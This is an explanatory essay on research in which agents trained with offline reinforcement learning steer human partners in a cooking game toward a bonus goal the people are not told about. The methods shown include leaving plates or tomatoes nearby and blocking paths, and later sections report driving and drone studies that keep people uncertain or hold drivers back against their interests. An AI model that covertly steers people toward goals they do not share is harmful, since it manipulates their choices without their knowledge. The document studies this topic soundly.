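# Learning to influence human behavior with offline reinforcement learning

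## The problem, the cooking game and learning from recorded play

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) tests whether software agents trained on recordings of people playing a cooperative cooking game in pairs can steer new human partners toward higher team scores. The three researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, presented the work in December 2023 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Only ten people served as partners, and in some of the tests the game had a bonus rule they did not know about. According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, teams with the trained agent averaged about 220 points on one such task, roughly 50 percent more than with the next best training method, and about 165 on another, roughly double the other methods' scores.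 In a separate set of tests, a more elaborate agent that also inferred what its partner was trying to do outscored the simpler kind by about 50 percent.

In this work, an agent influences a person when its actions change the person's behavior in a way that raises the agent's reward. The person does not have to benefit. In the cooking game they do, because both players share one score, but that does not show whether influence is acceptable in other settings.

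### Partners who make mistakes

Most earlier work on influence assumed that people act close to optimally. That assumption is reasonable for opponents in a competitive game and tolerable for drivers in traffic, but it is bad for teammates. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrated the difference with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent expects a perfect opponent to hold it to 3 points, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent heads for the branch with the best joint outcome, 8 points, but the human makes the wrong move and the team gets 1, the worst result on the tree.

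*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a common approach to influence in robotics, in which the robot models the reward the person is pursuing, then picks actions that lead the person into states where they are likelier to act as desired. If the model also assumes the person pursues this reward competently, its predictions go wrong where the person needs help. Other researchers trained robots against partners with scripted strategies, which avoids the question of how people err.

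Hong and colleagues considered a teammate who plays badly because of a cognitive bias or because they lack information that the agent has. To help, the agent has to learn from data about people how they make mistakes and how they react when a teammate does something unexpected.

The agent could practice with people, but standard reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so they would spend much of the training with an agent that behaves badly. Hong and colleagues rejected this as potentially unsafe. The danger is close to nil in a video game, so their argument is about the settings that the game stands in for. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where letting a half-trained system treat patients is unacceptable. They also note that practice with live people is expensive, which is true for games as well.

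A simulator would avoid both problems, but while a kitchen is easy to simulate, a human cook is hard. Carroll and colleagues trained models to imitate human players, and these sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into the other player, until the researchers added a rule that made them move at random. An agent that practices against a flawed model of a person can also learn to exploit the flaws, which doesn't help with a real person. Hong and colleagues therefore worked from a fixed set of recordings.

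### The kitchen

Carroll and colleagues built the game for research as a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move around a small grid of floor tiles, counters, pots and dispensers. At every timestep each player takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact", which does whatever the tile in front of the player allows, such as picking up an onion or setting it on a counter. The players put three ingredients in a pot, let the soup cook (for 20 timesteps in the 2019 version), put it on a plate and carry it to the serving area. Each delivered soup earns the team 20 points. The 2019 version had only onions, but Hong and colleagues' version also has tomatoes, which makes it possible to reward one recipe more than another.

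Much of the difficulty comes from the floor plan. In a layout called Forced Coordination, neither player can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, the efficient plan is to pass onions across a counter, which most people don't think of first.

Carroll and colleagues used the game to test self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play had produced programs that beat human experts at Go. Their self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse with a model of a human player. In the kitchen called Asymmetric Advantages, for instance, the agents had learned to use only the top pot. A human partner would start filling the bottom one while the agent waited for a soup from the top. They then recruited 60 people online and paired each of them with one type of agent. An agent that had trained with an imitation of human play outscored the self-play types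 in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two.

The gap was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guess that people figured out their odd partners and adjusted to them. If so, this is encouraging for research on influence, because an agent can change the behavior of a person who adapts to it.

Self-play in a single kitchen still has this weakness. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers on coordinating with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, and nearly all train and test in the same kitchen. Their own agent practiced in many computer-generated kitchens with a varied population of simulated partners. It outscored five other methods when paired with 73 human players in layouts it had never trained on. So an agent can now learn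 to coordinate with people without any recordings of them. But coordinating with a partner is easier than the task Hong and colleagues set, which was to change what the partner was doing in favor of a goal the partner did not know about. Practice with simulated partners gives little evidence of how a person responds to such influence.

### From recordings to values

Reinforcement learning describes play in a handful of terms. The state $s$ is the situation at one timestep. Hong and colleagues encode it as 64 numbers, mostly the positions of the other player and the nearest ingredients, plates and pots relative to the agent. The action $a$ is one of the six moves, the reward $r$ is the points earned at that timestep, and a policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions from states. A discount factor $\gamma$, which Hong and colleagues set to 0.99, shrinks later rewards: a 20-point soup delivered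 100 timesteps from now counts for $20 \times 0.99^{100}$, or about 7.3 points. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward to expect after taking it in a given state and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

This formula has no separate term for the partner. For the ego agent, the player whose behavior the algorithm is learning, the partner's moves are part of how the kitchen changes from one timestep to the next. If people in the recordings tend to pick up a plate that lies beside them, the soup that follows counts toward the Q-value of putting a plate there. An agent that maximizes Q-values will therefore influence people wherever the data indicate that doing so increases reward, without a special term for influence or an explicit model of the person.

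The simplest way to use recordings is behavior cloning (BC), which ignores Q-values. It trains a network to predict which action a person took in each state, and the agent then plays the predictions. Because BC ignores reward, it reproduces good and bad play alike and typically cannot do better than the people it copies. It also tends to drift, because one wrong move takes the agent into a state that nobody recorded, where another wrong move is likely. Levine and colleagues cite a result showing that, even when every recorded action is optimal, the best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the game.

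Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) starts from the same recordings and looks for the actions that earn the most reward, with no new trial and error. The data are a fixed set $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, each giving a state, the action someone took there, the reward and the next state. To improve on the recorded players, the algorithm has to estimate what would have happened had they acted differently. In an example from Levine and colleagues, a robot that has made soup from onions and meat, and from carrots and cucumbers, could plausibly learn to make it from onions and carrots by joining pieces of the two experiences. Researchers call this stitching. But if no recording comes near the high-reward states, the algorithm may have no way to discover them.

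### Why ordinary Q-learning overrates what nobody did

Q-learning, the standard way to estimate the value of the best available play, repeatedly moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ toward a target:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s', a')$$

This is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, according to the current estimate $\hat{Q}$. The maximum runs over all six actions, but people in the recordings may have taken only one or two of them in a state like $s'$. The network's values for the other actions are extrapolations, uncorrected by any data. Some will be too high and some too low, and the maximum selects the ones that are too high.

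Suppose every action in $s'$ is worth 10, but the network values one unrecorded action at 15. The target for the previous state then contains $0.99 \times 15 = 14.85$ instead of 9.9. That inflated value feeds into the target for the state before it, and so on back through the game. An agent learning online would soon try the overrated action, get a worse result than predicted and revise its estimate, but an offline agent can't try the action to discover the error.

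In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a standard algorithm on recordings of expert control of a simulated running robot. The resulting policy earned negative returns while its estimated Q-values were large and positive. Adding data, the usual cure for overfitting, did not fix the problem. Common stabilizing tricks from online learning only make the overestimates somewhat smaller, according to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025).

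### Conservative Q-learning

Hong and colleagues used a remedy called conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective. For a game with a short list of possible actions, each round of training looks for the Q-function that minimizes

$$\alpha \left( \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[Q(s,a)\right] \right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\right)^2\right]$$

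The squared expression on the right is ordinary Q-learning and measures how far each recorded action's value is from its target, where $\hat{Q}$ is the estimate from the previous round. The large bracket on the left is the penalty. Its log-sum-exp part, $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, is a smooth version of the maximum over all six actions, so minimizing it pushes down whichever values are highest. Subtracting the average value of the actions that people took pushes the values of those actions up. $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the fit to the targets.

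If the network values all six actions in a state at 10 and the recordings contain one of them, the log-sum-exp is $10 + \log 6 \approx 11.79$. Subtracting the recorded action's value of 10 leaves a penalty of about 1.79. If the network instead values one unrecorded action at 15, the log-sum-exp rises to about 15.03 and the penalty to about 5.03, so training can reduce the objective by lowering that action's value.

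With $\alpha = 1$, the slope of the penalty pushes the inflated action's value down with a strength of about 0.97, and pushes down each of the four unrecorded actions still at 10 with a strength of less than 0.01. The recorded action gets an upward push of about 0.99, which the squared error restrains if the value rises past its target. When all six values are equal, each unrecorded action still gets a downward push of about 0.17. CQL therefore lowers the values of unrecorded actions even when the network has not overestimated them. An unrecorded action that really was worth 15 would be pushed down just as hard as one wrongly valued at 15, so the method gives up some good moves in order to avoid overrated ones.

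Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimated value of the policy does not exceed its true value if $\alpha$ is large enough and the policy changes slowly during training, though individual Q-values may still be too high. In an experiment directly relevant to stitching, a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze using recordings that contain only parts of good routes. On one medium-sized maze, CQL scored 61.2 and behavior cloning scored 0. CQL does not always beat imitation, however. On one of the robot-hand tasks, behavior cloning scored 56.9 and CQL scored about 40.

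Hong and colleagues' table of training settings omits $\alpha$, so anyone repeating their work will have to choose a value. They might also choose a newer algorithm. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the excess pessimism by computing targets over several recorded steps at a time, and report consistently better scores than methods that use one-step targets, as CQL does.

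For influence, the penalty's most important feature is that it lowers the value of actions that people did not take in a given kind of state. A long sequence that no pair of players ever completed can keep its high value, as long as each step has support somewhere in the recordings.

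## Learning to influence a partner from data without successful influence

People playing Overcooked rarely try to influence each other. According to Hong and colleagues, they mostly respond to their partner by taking on the next available task, so recordings of ordinary games contain few examples of influence for an agent to copy. The first experiment tests whether CQL can learn to influence a partner in a way that none of the recorded players did.

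### Two bonus rules

In Human Deliver, a task set in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, a soup earns 40 points instead of 20 if the human carries it to the serving area. In Tomato Bonus, set in the Forced Coordination kitchen, a soup earns 40 points if it contains only tomatoes. The agent trains for the bonus, but nobody tells the human partner about it. None of the six actions is a message, so the agent can't explain the rule and has to make the more valuable choice easier or more obvious for the partner.

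Hong and colleagues hid the bonus rule because ordinary Overcooked is so simple that people's strategies were often close to optimal, which left an agent little to improve. When the rule is hidden, even a skilled player performs badly, but only because they lack information. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an agent can help someone who knows the goal but pursues it badly because of a cognitive bias.

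### Recording and relabeling

For each kitchen, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games of 1,200 timesteps, played by pairs of people under the ordinary rules. They added 5 games in which the person in the ego agent's role earned a small extra reward, unknown to the partner, for moving ingredients to counters. The extra reward made the recorded play more varied and less efficient. If the 5 extra games were as long as the others, the data for one kitchen total 30,000 timesteps. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent in simulated kitchens for 3 billion timesteps.

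None of the recorded players was trying to earn the bonus, so Hong and colleagues used reward relabeling, which rescores old recordings by the rules of a new task. Only $r$ changes in each transition $(s, a, r, s')$. For Human Deliver, a delivery by the partner now earns 40 points, a delivery by the ego player still earns 20, and the small rewards for moving ingredients disappear. Relabeling works for any rule that depends only on what the recordings contain, such as who delivered a soup or what was in it.

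Relabeling can't show how people would have played had they known the new rule. That isn't a problem here because the partners in the test don't know the rule either. If they did, the recordings would be a poor guide to their behavior.

CQL then trains a three-layer network that takes the 64 hand-made features as input and outputs a Q-value for each of the six actions. The agent always takes the action with the highest value. Training runs for 20,000 updates on batches of 256 transitions, so with 30,000 transitions, training uses each one about 170 times on average.

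### How putting down a plate becomes valuable

Hong and colleagues give an example with two recordings in which neither player is trying to influence anyone. In one, a player carrying a plate decides to fetch onions instead and leaves the plate on a counter. In the other, a player notices a plate close by, abandons what they were doing and uses the plate to serve a soup.

After relabeling for Human Deliver, the soup in the second recording is worth 40 points if the partner served it. Q-learning passes this value backward from the delivery to the partner picking up the plate, then to the state in which the plate lies beside the partner. In the first recording, the ego player puts down the plate, which leads to a similar state. The target for that action includes the discounted value of the state, so it rises too. CQL's penalty doesn't cancel the increase, because a person took this action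 in the recording.

Suppose, for illustration, that a soup is ready and either player could deliver it 20 timesteps from now. With a discount factor of 0.99, a delivery by the human is worth $40 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 32.7$ points now, and a delivery by the agent is worth $20 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 16.4$. If the human takes the plate with probability $p$, and the team earns nothing otherwise, passing the plate is worth $32.7p$ points, which is better than the agent delivering the soup itself when $p$ is more than one half.

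Failure would usually cost less than this, because the agent could go back for the plate. If it then delivered the soup 40 timesteps from now, that would be worth about 13.4 points, and passing would pay when

$$32.7p + 13.4(1-p) > 16.4$$

which is true for any $p$ above about 15 percent. Under the ordinary rules, a delivery by the partner would also be worth only 16.4, so passing the plate could never beat delivering the soup. The recorded actions are identical in both cases, and the relabeled reward alone makes passing worthwhile.

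The estimate of $p$ is less certain than the arithmetic. It is based on how often people in the recordings took a plate that was near them, but some of them may have been going to get a plate anyway. The features describe the partner's position but not their intentions, so the estimate could be too high for how often a plate would divert someone busy with onions. This is one reason a test with new people matters.

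### What stitching needs

Offline RL can stitch two recordings together only if they pass through the same state, or through states that the network represents similarly. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which applies offline RL to scheduling problems, explains that useful pieces are much easier to find than complete examples because, under random play, the chance of recording a particular sequence shrinks exponentially with its length. With six possible actions, a given sequence of 20 actions would turn up about once in 3.7 quadrillion attempts. People don't play at random, but 25 games are still far more likely to contain the pieces of a good strategy than the whole of it.

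The recordings do have to contain the separate parts of the trick. If no player had ever left a plate on a counter, CQL would have been very unlikely to discover the trick. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on varied behavior in the recordings, and they used the 5 extra games to get that variety.

Those games also make the result a bit less impressive, I think mostly for Tomato Bonus. A player who earns points for moving ingredients to counters will sometimes leave tomatoes where the partner can reach them, which is close to what the agent needs to do. The recordings may contain no deliberate influence, but Hong and colleagues did reward people for some of the actions that influence requires.

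States also overlap more easily in this game than in most real settings. Players stand on whole tiles, and the features give positions relative to the agent, so moments from different games can give the network nearly identical inputs. A robot arm moves through continuous space, where the chance that two recordings pass through exactly the same state approaches zero, as *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. That paper proposes making the policy choose similar actions in nearby states, so that recordings that come close to each other can still connect.

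Stitching may not need an algorithm like CQL. In the textbook view, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), passing value backward gives such algorithms an advantage over models that imitate whole recorded sequences, which may fail to produce a combination that no recording contains. But in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025), Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues found that Monte Carlo methods can also stitch, even though they learn from the total reward that followed an action and don't use an estimate of the next state's value. Their results suggest that ordinary generalization in larger networks may achieve some of what researchers had credited to passing value backward. Hong and colleagues also expected other offline RL methods to work in place of CQL.

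### The test with people

Hong and colleagues collected 30 games of 400 timesteps with their ten human partners for each kitchen and training method. They compared CQL with BC trained on all the recordings and with BC trained only on the 10 highest-scoring games. In an October 2023 revision, they added a third comparison, Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no human recordings.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, developed Fictitious Co-Play to produce agents that can cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They first trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points, so that the agents developed different habits. They saved each one before training, when it reached half of its final score, and at the end of training, which gave them partners of varying skill. They then trained a new agent to play well with every agent in this pool,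 keeping the pool fixed.

When the pool included the weaker partners, which were earlier saved versions, the agent and an imitation of a human player made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 without them. In an online study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play outscored both self-play and an agent that had practiced with an imitation of human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

CQL beat all of these methods in both bonus tasks. It scored about 220 points in Human Deliver, where it had the 50 percent lead that Science News Explores reported, and about 165 in Tomato Bonus, where it had the twofold lead. An earlier version of the paper also included games under the ordinary rules, where CQL's lead over the two kinds of BC was smaller. This fits the explanation that imitation works worst when the people being imitated had a different goal.

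The victory over Fictitious Co-Play is weaker evidence than it seems. Strouse and colleagues had warned that their method may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach the task, and a secret bonus guarantees such a mismatch. The method's practice partners train for the same reward as the agent. If that reward includes a bonus for tomato soup, the skilled partners already make tomato soup, and the agent gets little practice with competent players who have no reason to make it.

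*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) had described a similar failure months before the revision. In one of its kitchens, onion soup was more efficient, so every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make only that. When a human partner started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and produced a worthless mixture.

Yu and colleagues' solution, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each practice partner a private reward, with random weights on events such as picking up an ingredient or delivering a soup. The agent still trains to maximize the game's score. Yu and colleagues wanted agents that accommodate people's preferences, but the same setup could represent Hong and colleagues' task. The practice partner's private reward would be the ordinary score, and the agent's reward would include the bonus. This would have been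 a fairer test of whether human recordings are necessary, although it requires a simulator and Hong and colleagues' method does not.

### Whether the agent changed what people did

A high score doesn't show that the agent influenced its partner. In Human Deliver, a team can reach 220 points with five or six soups delivered mostly by the human, or with eleven delivered by the agent. An agent that cooked faster could raise the score without changing its partner's behavior.

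Hong and colleagues therefore looked at how the agent played. In one game they illustrate, the agent moves a plate to a counter near its partner and leaves to collect ingredients for the next soup. The partner, who is carrying an onion, puts it down and plates the finished soup. They found no players passing plates this way in the recordings. This is better evidence for the stitching explanation than the score is, because the agent did something new and the person responded as the explanation predicts. But it doesn't show how much of the 50 percent gain came from such moments. Counting the human's deliveries under each training method would help answer that.

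The October 2023 revision also reports that scores were higher in the last 100 timesteps of a game than in the first 100. This rise would be expected if the agent gradually changed how its partner plays, but any competent team will also tend to score less in the first 100 timesteps. The pot starts empty, and the players have to collect three ingredients and wait for them to cook before they can serve anything.

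The score may also rise because people improve with practice. Some of the self-play agents that Carroll and colleagues tested kept taking one route to the serving area even when a person was in the way, and people learned during the game to move. Those agents had not been trained to influence humans. A rise in the score is therefore evidence of deliberate influence only to the extent that it exceeds the rise in teams with other agents, which face the same empty pot and also give people time to practice.

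The sample is also small. If the games were evenly divided, each person played three games per kitchen and method, and three games by the same person are not independent. A couple of players unusually inclined to pick up nearby plates could noticeably change an average. It would still be surprising if chance alone produced a twofold difference, but the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. Some people may also have guessed the bonus, if the game displayed the score and they saw it jump by 40.

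### Better practice partners

Fictitious Co-Play is no longer a strong baseline. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a method that trains a generative model of partners and samples new practice partners from it. With real people in one kitchen, an agent trained this way scored 88, compared with 64 for the best earlier method that used the same kind of simulated population. The best results came from using human recordings to choose which partners to generate. Gaps in the data still limit the agent, which didn't learn to use tomatoes when the original population had never learned to use them.

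The five methods that Zhang and colleagues' agent outscored in 2026 also included Fictitious Co-Play, from which they borrowed the idea of saving practice partners at several stages of training. They could estimate the partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and this estimate loosely matched how much Overcooked experience people reported. A repeat of Hong and colleagues' experiment could now compare CQL with a much stronger alternative, an agent that practices with partners who are modeled on the same human recordings and know only the ordinary rules.

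## Tracking a partner's strategy and trying to change it

Passing a plate is a good move in Human Deliver whenever a soup is ready, whatever the partner plans to do next, but blocking the partner's way to the onions helps only while they are heading there. Suppose all-tomato soups earn double and only the agent knows it. Hong and colleagues describe an agent that first leaves tomatoes near its partner and, if the partner keeps walking toward the onions, stands in the way. Once the partner turns to the tomatoes, the agent should get back to cooking.

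Plain CQL has trouble learning when to block, because the 64 features show where the partner is at one moment but not how they got there. A partner on the way to the onions can look the same as one walking past them to the tomatoes, so the Q-value of blocking averages over both cases. Suppose the two cases are equally common, and blocking is worth 12 points if the partner wants onions and 4 if they want tomatoes, while cooking is worth 8 in the first case and 12 in the second. An agent that can't distinguish the cases learns averages of 8 for blocking and 10 for cooking, so it never blocks. It would get 12 points in both cases if it could block only the partners who want onions and cook otherwise.

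A lasting change in the partner's strategy is also worth much more than one diverted trip, because a soup takes three ingredients and earns double only if all three are tomatoes. If the partner supplies all three, one soup in eight earns double when they pick a tomato half the time, and about 73 percent do when they pick one nine times in ten.

### A partner whose plan can shift

Hong and colleagues represent the partner's current plan or habit as a latent strategy $z$, which the agent cannot observe. They add it to the Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions and rewards, and call the result a hidden MDP. It has two rules for what happens next:

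$$s' \sim P(s' \mid s, a, z), \qquad z' \sim P^{z}(z' \mid s, a, z)$$

The rule on the left gives the kitchen's next state, which depends on $z$ because the partner also moves around and picks things up. The rule on the right gives the partner's next strategy, which depends partly on what the agent just did. Standing in front of the onions can therefore keep the partner from reaching onions they still want, or it can lead them to stop wanting onions. Only the second effect, a change in $z$, is likely to last after the agent stops blocking.

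The approach builds on *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020). That paper's algorithm, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), assumes that the other player's strategy stays fixed during an interaction and can change only between interactions. In the main test, a robot arm learned to block shots in air hockey while a second arm aimed away from where the last block had been. LILI blocked 91 percent of the last 100 shots, compared with 44 percent for a standard algorithm that didn't model the opponent.

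The robot also earned a bonus for blocks on the left, and LILI got the opponent to shoot left 41 percent of the time, compared with about a third without any steering. LILI could have reached at most about half, because the opponent never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

People were harder to play against. LILI had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which often failed when humans shot imperfectly. For the recorded test with a person, Xie and colleagues used a simpler version of LILI that maximized reward in the current round only. It blocked 29 of 40 shots by one expert, while the standard algorithm blocked 18. This is evidence that a robot can anticipate how a person will adapt, but not that it can influence that change.

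LILI also learns by interacting with a partner, which Hong and colleagues wanted to avoid. Their version learns from recorded interactions and lets the partner's strategy change at any timestep.

### Inferring the strategy from recent play

Nobody labeled the recordings with what each player was planning, so the method has to find a useful description of strategy without labels. It trains two networks together. The encoder, $f(z \mid h)$, takes the recent history $h$, meaning the last few timesteps of play, and outputs a probability distribution over $z$. The decoder, $d(s' \mid s, a, z)$, takes the current state, the agent's action and a sample of $z$, and predicts the next state. If $z$ contains accurate information about where the partner is going, the predictions improve. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that maximize

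$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s',h) \sim \mathcal{D},\; z \sim f(z \mid h)}\left[\log d(s' \mid s, a, z)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f(z \mid h) \,\|\, p_0(z)\right)\right]$$

The expression on the left is high when the decoder gives a high probability to what happened next. The one on the right is a penalty that discourages abrupt changes in the inferred strategy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $p_0$ is the distribution that the encoder produced one timestep earlier (at the start of a game, a standard normal distribution). LILI doesn't need this penalty because its $z$ can't change during an interaction.

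Suppose all the distributions have a variance of 1. Moving the mean of $z$ by 3 then adds a penalty of $3^2/2 = 4.5$. If the new $z$ raises the probability of what happened next from one sixth to 0.9, the gain is $\ln 5.4 \approx 1.69$ per timestep, so the total gain exceeds the penalty only if the better predictions last for at least three timesteps. The inferred strategy therefore shouldn't change much if the partner takes one odd step on the way to the onions, but it should if the partner turns around and keeps walking.

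The networks that Hong and colleagues trained differ from this formula, so a replication should follow the paper's appendix. In Overcooked, the partner's strategy affects only a small part of the next state, the partner's position, so a decoder could predict most of the state well while ignoring $z$. According to the appendix, the decoder instead predicts which of the six actions the partner took, using $z$ alone. The encoder takes the previous four states and outputs $z$ as eight numbers.

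Because of this difference, "strategy" here means something closer to a short-term forecast than to a plan in the ordinary sense. Four timesteps are enough to see which way someone is walking, but not whether they have preferred onions all game. And because this decoder doesn't receive the state, $z$ has to contain whatever helps predict the partner's next move, including whether a counter is in the way. This may be enough for an agent to decide whether to block a path, but it captures the partner's long-term habits poorly.

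Latent offline RL combines the encoder with CQL, which is unchanged except that $Q(s,a,z)$ replaces $Q(s,a)$ throughout its objective. Blocking the onions can now have a high value for one $z$ and a low value for another. If partners in the recordings tended to fetch tomatoes after someone blocked their way to the onions, the estimated value of blocking comes to include the value of the tomato soups that followed.

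The encoder relies on whatever the partner's recent moves reveal. In Ghose and colleagues' more active approach, a robot steers a person toward states where different goals would lead to different next actions. In their cooking and hide-and-seek tasks, the robot identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than with other methods. But the method needs a list of possible goals in advance and assumes that the person keeps the same goal throughout an interaction, so it couldn't represent a cook who stops pursuing onions halfway through a game.

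### Testing the agent that tracks its partner

Hong and colleagues tested latent offline RL in Counter Circuit and Open Asymmetric Advantages, two kitchens where players can get in each other's way. All-tomato soups earned double. The researchers recorded 20 games of 1,200 timesteps for each kitchen. This time they told the player in the ego agent's role about the bonus and told the partner that he or she was missing some information.

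They did this so the recordings would include reasonably successful attempts at influence. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can learn when to use influence that people have already tried. It is not evidence that offline RL can invent influence from data that contain none.

The recorded partners also knew there was something to find out, which probably made them quicker to respond to hints. If the people in the test weren't told this, the recordings would overstate how readily they respond.

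The same ten people served as partners, with 30 games of 400 timesteps for each kitchen and method. If they had already played Tomato Bonus, some may have guessed that tomatoes were worth more, though this would have helped every method.

Hong and colleagues compared latent offline RL against BC, plain offline RL and memory offline RL, which feeds a history of states directly into CQL without training an encoder to predict what the partner will do. Both latent and memory offline RL scored far above BC and plain offline RL. Latent offline RL led plain offline RL by roughly 50 percent, as Science News Explores reported.

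Latent offline RL also scored noticeably better than memory offline RL, even though both had the same information about the partner. Hong and colleagues suggest that training is more effective when the agent learns how people behave separately from how to influence them. This is plausible with so little data. Twenty games contain 24,000 timesteps of partner behavior but far fewer soup deliveries, and rewards alone don't directly show which parts of the history matter. With many more recordings, memory offline RL might do as well.

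### A changed strategy or a blocked path

Hong and colleagues illustrate one game in which the agent blocks the onions until its partner turns to the tomatoes, then goes back to its own work. But we can't tell from one game how much of the agent's lead came from changing what its partners did.

An agent that only adapted to people would also benefit from tracking their strategies. For instance, if it noticed that its partner was about to fill a pot with onions, it might take its own tomatoes elsewhere. This would raise the score without changing what the partner wanted to cook.

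An agent can be quite effective by adapting to its partners without trying to change them. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes one such agent, TALENTS, which plays Overcooked. Its training starts with recordings of simulated players, which an algorithm groups by type of strategy. During a game, the agent predicts what a partner of each type would do next and updates its estimate of the partner's type according to which predictions were right. The estimate can change several times in one game. TALENTS outscored earlier methods with new human partners in a version of the game with two recipes and time pressure. So a higher score from tracking a partner is not, by itself, evidence of influence.

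If people did fetch more tomatoes when they played with latent offline RL, the agent may have changed their strategy. Someone whose teammate keeps standing in front of the onions could reasonably infer that the teammate wants tomatoes. But they may also take a tomato only because they can't reach the onions, and go back to onions as soon as the path is clear.

The paper doesn't test whether the change lasts once the blocking stops. Researchers could let the agent block as usual in the first half of a game and prevent it from blocking in the second. If its partners still chose tomatoes more often in the second half than the partners of an agent that had never blocked anyone, that would be good evidence that their strategy had changed. The existing games might already give a rough answer, because the agent stops blocking once its partner turns away from the onions. Researchers could measure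 how long people kept using tomatoes after that.

### Whether influence survives repetition

People may also learn to ignore or avoid an agent's influence. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, with 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator. Each participant encountered an autonomous car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or try to pass. The simulator participants drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and first practiced without the autonomous car until they consistently reached expert-level scores.

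The car's influence weakened over time. Online participants chose to pass it significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at the start. Drivers in the simulator got significantly farther along the road in the last encounter than in the first in all three settings. They had practiced beforehand, so better control of the vehicle probably doesn't explain much of the change.

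This car differed from the Overcooked agent in its method and its goal. Its game-theoretic method treated each encounter as a separate game in which the car moved first and the driver made the best reply, so the method assumed that people would react the same way every time. The car's goal conflicted with the drivers' because its reward increased when they slowed down, while their scores increased when they made progress. This gave the drivers a good reason to find a way around it.

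A cook who shares a score with the agent has less reason to resist, although one who doesn't know about the bonus may see a blocked path as a mistake to work around. The driving results therefore don't show that influence in Overcooked would fade, but they make early success weak evidence that it would last. Hong and colleagues' partners played only a few games with each agent.

Sagheb and colleagues argue that methods based on a latent strategy, including latent offline RL, leave out slow changes in how people respond. Their remedy is a second hidden variable, $\phi$:

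$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t), \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

$a_R$ and $a_H$ are the robot's and the human's actions. In the driving example, $z$ is whether the driver is currently cautious or aggressive, and $\phi$ is the set of rules by which they switch. A driver may at first slow down whenever the car merges in front of them, but after enough merges they may start speeding up to keep it out. Methods with only $z$ treat these rules as constant. The new method estimates both variables and chooses actions based on how they will affect both. Exact planning quickly becomes impractical as the problem grows, so Sagheb and colleagues also derived an approximation that takes less computation.

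In a test of the approximation, a drone repeatedly crossed the path of 11 people carrying blocks across a room. The approximation rewards the drone for keeping people uncertain about its goal. In practice, the drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. Over 25 encounters per person, it spent significantly less time backing up than a game-theoretic drone.

For the fuller version, 20 people drove alongside three kinds of autonomous car, meeting each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The new method held drivers back significantly more than the game-theoretic car in both settings, and it still influenced them at the end. It also did better than a game-theoretic car with random noise added to its actions, so noise alone was not enough to match it. Participants found the new car harder to predict than the other two.

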